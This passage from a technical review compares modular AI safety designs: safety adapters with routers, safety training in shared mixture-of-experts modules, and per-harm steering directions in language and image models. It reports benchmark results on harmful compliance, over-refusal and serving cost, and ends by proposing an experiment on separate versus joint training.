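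Both columns matter because a meaningless answer could count as safe. The random adapters were safe 80.5% of the time but gave almost no useful information.

The developers also trained a single adapter on all the safe and unsafe answers together, and it gave safe answers only 9.5% of the time. This comparison isn't a fair test of joint training either. The training data had more than 10,000 unsafe answers per category and only 800 safe answers in total, so the adapter mostly learned to be unsafe.

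SafeMoE rarely refused harmless requests. Its 18-expert version refused 1.86% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set, compared with 1.33% for the base model. But it scored lower than the base model on tests of maths and general knowledge. The experts also still contain the harmful knowledge, and anyone with access to the weights could use an expert without the safe router.

### Safety in the part that always runs

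Many recent mixture-of-experts models also have *shared experts*, which process every token whatever the router chooses. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) adds adapters only to these shared experts and trains the adapters with DPO on 41,251 pairs of safer and less safe answers. This separates safety from most of the model's other abilities, but it trains for all the harms together.

SEAL made all four chat models tested safer, and the number of parameters it changed was at most 0.25% of the model's total. The share of harmful requests that the model complied with fell from 61.3% to 8.5% in DeepSeekMoE-16B, and from 5.8% to 1.1% in Qwen3.5, which was already fairly safe. Average scores on five tests of general ability fell by less than one point in every model. None of those tests measures over-refusal, so the models may have become safer partly by refusing more often in general.

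Meng and colleagues trained different experts in Qwen1.5 to see whether the choice of experts mattered. They used a version of SEAL that discourages changes to neurons already important for safety. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Experts trained | Compliance with harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Three routed experts | 22.2 |
| Ten routed experts | 18.8 |
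| Shared experts | 13.1 |
| Shared experts and three routed experts | **8.2** |
| Shared experts and ten routed experts | 8.9 |

Training the shared experts helped much more than training three routed experts, which changes about as many parameters. It also helped more than training ten routed experts, which changes four to five times as many. Under another training method, the shared experts again did much better, with compliance of 11.7% compared with 24.6% for routed experts with a similar number of trained parameters.

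This is probably because a routed expert learns only from the tokens it receives and can't help with a request that is sent elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues' system has a similar weakness, since a good adapter is useless if the router doesn't choose it. But a developer could put separate adapters for fraud and self-harm in the shared expert, so the result doesn't show that all harms should share one module.

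Comparing SafeMoE with SEAL can't settle whether separate modules scale better than joint training, because SafeMoE started from a base model without safety training, while SEAL started from chat models that already had some. Their training data, tests and judges also differ.

### When directions weaken each other

A developer can also use a separate steering direction for each harm. The clearest evidence that such directions interfere comes from image generation. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps.

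At each step, the model predicts the noise in the current image $z_t$. To find the direction for harm $i$, the method compares the prediction for a list of harmful keywords, $c_i$, with the prediction for no text at all:

$$g_i = \epsilon(z_t, c_i) - \epsilon(z_t)$$

It then steers the image away from $g_i$. To cover several harms, existing methods put the keywords for all of the harms into one list and compute a single direction from it.

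Xiang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful images, with the matching direction in bold.

| Direction to steer away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Sexual content | **3.2** | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | **6.2** |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
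| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

For sexual prompts, the matching direction removed nearly all the harmful images, but the direction combining all seven categories removed only about a quarter. For violent prompts, every direction helped, including those for other harms. The combined direction worked better than any mismatched one but much less well than the matching one.

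Part of this difference may come from the detectors. The researchers used a nudity detector for the sexual prompts and a classifier that detects many kinds of disturbing content for the violent ones. Steering away from almost any harm could reduce disturbing content in general without reducing nudity.

Xiang and colleagues call the problem *harmful conflict*, which covers two effects. One is that steering away from one harm may increase another. The evidence for this is weak. Steering away from hate produced 26 more harmful images from the 500 sexual prompts, which could be due to chance. The increase almost disappeared with a more detailed keyword list, and in the newer Stable Diffusion 3, steering away from hate slightly reduced harm.

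The other effect is that combining categories dilutes the direction that matters, and this was much more consistent. Here are the results for sexual prompts in other set-ups:

| Set-up | No steering | Sexual content only | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names as keywords | 67.2 | 12.2 | 42.9 |
| More detailed keywords | 67.2 | 2.8 | 25.8 |
| SAFREE, a method that changes the text input | 67.2 | 32.6 | 63.0 |
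| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0 | 7.8 | 18.2 |

The loss ranged from about 10 points in Stable Diffusion 3 to more than 30 with category names or SAFREE.

A simple calculation shows why dilution depends on how similar the harms are. Suppose $K$ directions have length 1 and every pair has cosine similarity $c$. If a developer adds them and scales the sum back to length 1, the share of each direction's original strength that remains is

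$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)c}{K}}$$

If seven directions are at right angles, each keeps only 38% of its strength, compared with 91% if the cosine between them is 0.8. The image methods combine keywords rather than adding vectors, so the formula is only a rough guide to them. The four harm directions that Joad and colleagues compared in Gemma had cosines of 0.73 to 0.92, which suggests that combining directions should do less damage in a language model.

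Xiang and colleagues address this by choosing a single harm category at each step. They compute the direction of the user's prompt, $g_p$, in the same way as the harmful directions, then steer away from the category whose direction has the highest cosine similarity with $g_p$.

On the benchmark that supplied the sexual and violent prompts, this cut the overall rate of harmful images from 25.2% to 9.8%. On three other benchmarks, the improvement ranged from 2.5 to 5.9 points.

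Letting a language model choose the category was less reliable. When GPT-4o picked one at the start, harmful images fell to 12.3% on the first benchmark. But on another benchmark, Unsafe Diffusion, they rose to 20.1%, worse than the 15.7% from using the combined direction with no router. Choosing the category at every step gave 9.8%.

### Several harms in one request

Choosing one direction may not be enough if a request involves several harms. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, address this in language models with a method called CAM-Steer. It computes each category's direction by subtracting average activations, as in the studies of refusal directions, then works in three stages:

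1. **Estimate the risks.** For each category, compare the request's activation with the average activations for safe and unsafe examples. This gives a risk score $w_k$ from 0 to 1.
2. **Combine the directions.** Weight each category's direction towards safety, $g_k$, by its risk score and add them up: $q = \sum_k w_k g_k$.
3. **Steer.** Rotate the activation towards $q$, by a larger angle when the estimated risk is higher.

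The rotation changes the activation's direction but keeps its length. If every risk score is zero, the activation stays as it was.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 1,400 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, 200 for each of seven categories. The method raised the share of safe responses from Llama-3.1-8B from 72.4% to 92.7%. They then changed one part of it at a time. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

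| Version | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93.8 | 92.7 | 97.5 |
| Equal weights for all directions | 91.9 | 90.1 | 96.2 |
| Only the direction with the highest risk | 93.1 | 90.6 | 97.3 |
| One detector and one direction for all harms | 88.0 | 87.9 | 96.2 |
| Adding the direction instead of rotating | 87.4 | 83.6 | 95.9 |

Using a single detector and direction for all harms reduced performance by 1.3 to 5.8 points. This is the fairest comparison of separate and combined modules among these studies, because the rest of the method stayed much the same. But it changes both the detectors and the directions at once, so we can't tell which benefited from separation. Steering by adding directions instead of rotating reduced performance even more in all three models, so the steering method mattered at least as much as using a separate detector and direction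 for each harm.

Giving all the directions equal weight made results only 1.3 to 2.6 points worse, a much smaller loss than combining categories caused in the image experiments. This fits the calculation above, since similar directions lose little strength when added together.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues used 628 prompts that each involved two to five harms. The share of safe responses from Qwen3-8B rose as follows:

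| Harms in the prompt | Number of prompts | No steering | CAM-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 200 | 81.5 | 86.5 |
| Three | 200 | 83.5 | 91.0 |
| Four | 200 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| Five | 28 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

CAM-Steer helped on prompts involving up to four harms, but too few prompts involved five to draw any conclusion. Overall, it reached 88.9%, about ten prompts ahead of the 87.3% for SafeSteer, an older method that had the advantage of being given each prompt's true categories. The comparison with using only the highest-risk direction used the other prompt set, so it doesn't show how much combining directions helps when a request involves several harms.

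One example shows why it might. When a request about suicide involved a firearm, the model gave supportive advice under two other steering methods but then included dangerous details. With CAM-Steer, it gave support and left those details out. A self-harm policy and a weapons policy could together require this combination.

CAM-Steer caused little over-refusal. With Llama, it scored 96.0% on XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 85.0% for a simpler method that always adds a steering direction.

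### What each design makes easier

Here is how the designs compare on practical questions. SEAL belongs in the first column because it trains one module on every harm.

| | One module for all harms | Adapters and a router | Experts for each token | Weighted directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adding a category** | Retrain the module | Train an adapter and retrain the router | Train an expert and retrain the router | Compute a direction and set its thresholds |
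| **Several harms at once** | Can handle them if training covers them | Corrects one | Combines two experts per layer | Combines any number |
| **Serving cost** | Little or none | Routing and a second answer | Memory for every expert | Little or none |
| **Unforeseen harm** | The module still runs | The router may find no harm | Existing experts may help | The model may get no steering |

The strongest argument for modules is that they make it easier to add a category. CAM-Steer worked well when it estimated its directions from as few as ten examples per category, though it needs other examples to set the thresholds. Training a new adapter takes more data but leaves the old adapters unchanged. However, the router changes and could start sending inputs from old categories to the new adapter, so a developer would still have to retest every category, as with joint training.

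The memory and compute needed to serve separate modules depend heavily on the design. An adapter of the size used in SafeMoE has about 57 million parameters, so 18 of them add about a billion to a 7-billion-parameter model. The model uses only two adapters per layer for each token, but all 18 have to be in memory or load quickly.

Campbell and colleagues' adapters change the model only after a special marker in the text, so they can reuse the base model's computation from before the marker. Ordinary LoRA adapters have to reprocess the whole conversation, so they need more computation to start each correction. With Campbell and colleagues' adapters, the delay before the first token stayed constant as conversations grew longer, but the system still has to generate a second answer whenever it corrects the first.

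Steering methods also differ in how much time they add. CAM-Steer had no measurable effect on total response time because it changes only one token's activation at one layer. Xiang and colleagues' main method makes an extra noise prediction for each category at every step, so covering seven categories increased the time per image from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds. Their version that changes the text input added less than 0.1 seconds.

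Combinations of modules are hard to test thoroughly. Fourteen categories can form 91 pairs and 364 groups of three. With 18 experts, SafeMoE has 153 possible pairs at each layer, and the pair it uses can change with every token, so a developer can test only a small sample of the resulting behaviour. Campbell and colleagues' system is easier to check because it uses one adapter at a time, but for the same reason it can't correct two harms together.

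Any design that must recognise a category of harm before acting may miss unforeseen harms. A router may label a new kind of harm harmless, and CAM-Steer may give it a risk score of zero. The user would then get the base model's response. SafeMoE's results on categories without an expert are encouraging, but its experts run on every request, harmful or not.

These results favour a mixed design, with general safety training in a part of the model that always runs and specialist modules for harms that need a different response. SEAL's experiment gives some support for this, since training the shared experts and three routed experts together worked better than training either group alone. But those routed experts didn't specialise in particular harms, so the experiment doesn't show whether a self-harm specialist would improve on good general training.

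### A fair test of separate training

A matched experiment could build on SafeMoE's controls by training four small adapters, each on a different harm, and one adapter with four times the rank on all four harms. Both versions would start from the same instruction-following model and use the same safe answers and number of training steps.

A comparison should test the specialist modules twice, first with the correct harm category supplied and then with a router choosing it. If the specialists can't beat the joint adapter even with perfect routing, separating the harms didn't prevent any meaningful interference. If they beat it with perfect routing but do worse than it with the router, the harms do interfere, but routing errors outweigh the benefit of separating them.

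The four harms should include self-harm or another category that calls for something other than refusal, because the training objectives are most likely to conflict there. The tests should also include harmless requests, requests that combine two harms, and a fifth harm that neither version was trained on. Repeating the experiment with eight and then 14 categories would show whether the advantage of separate modules grows or shrinks as harms are added.
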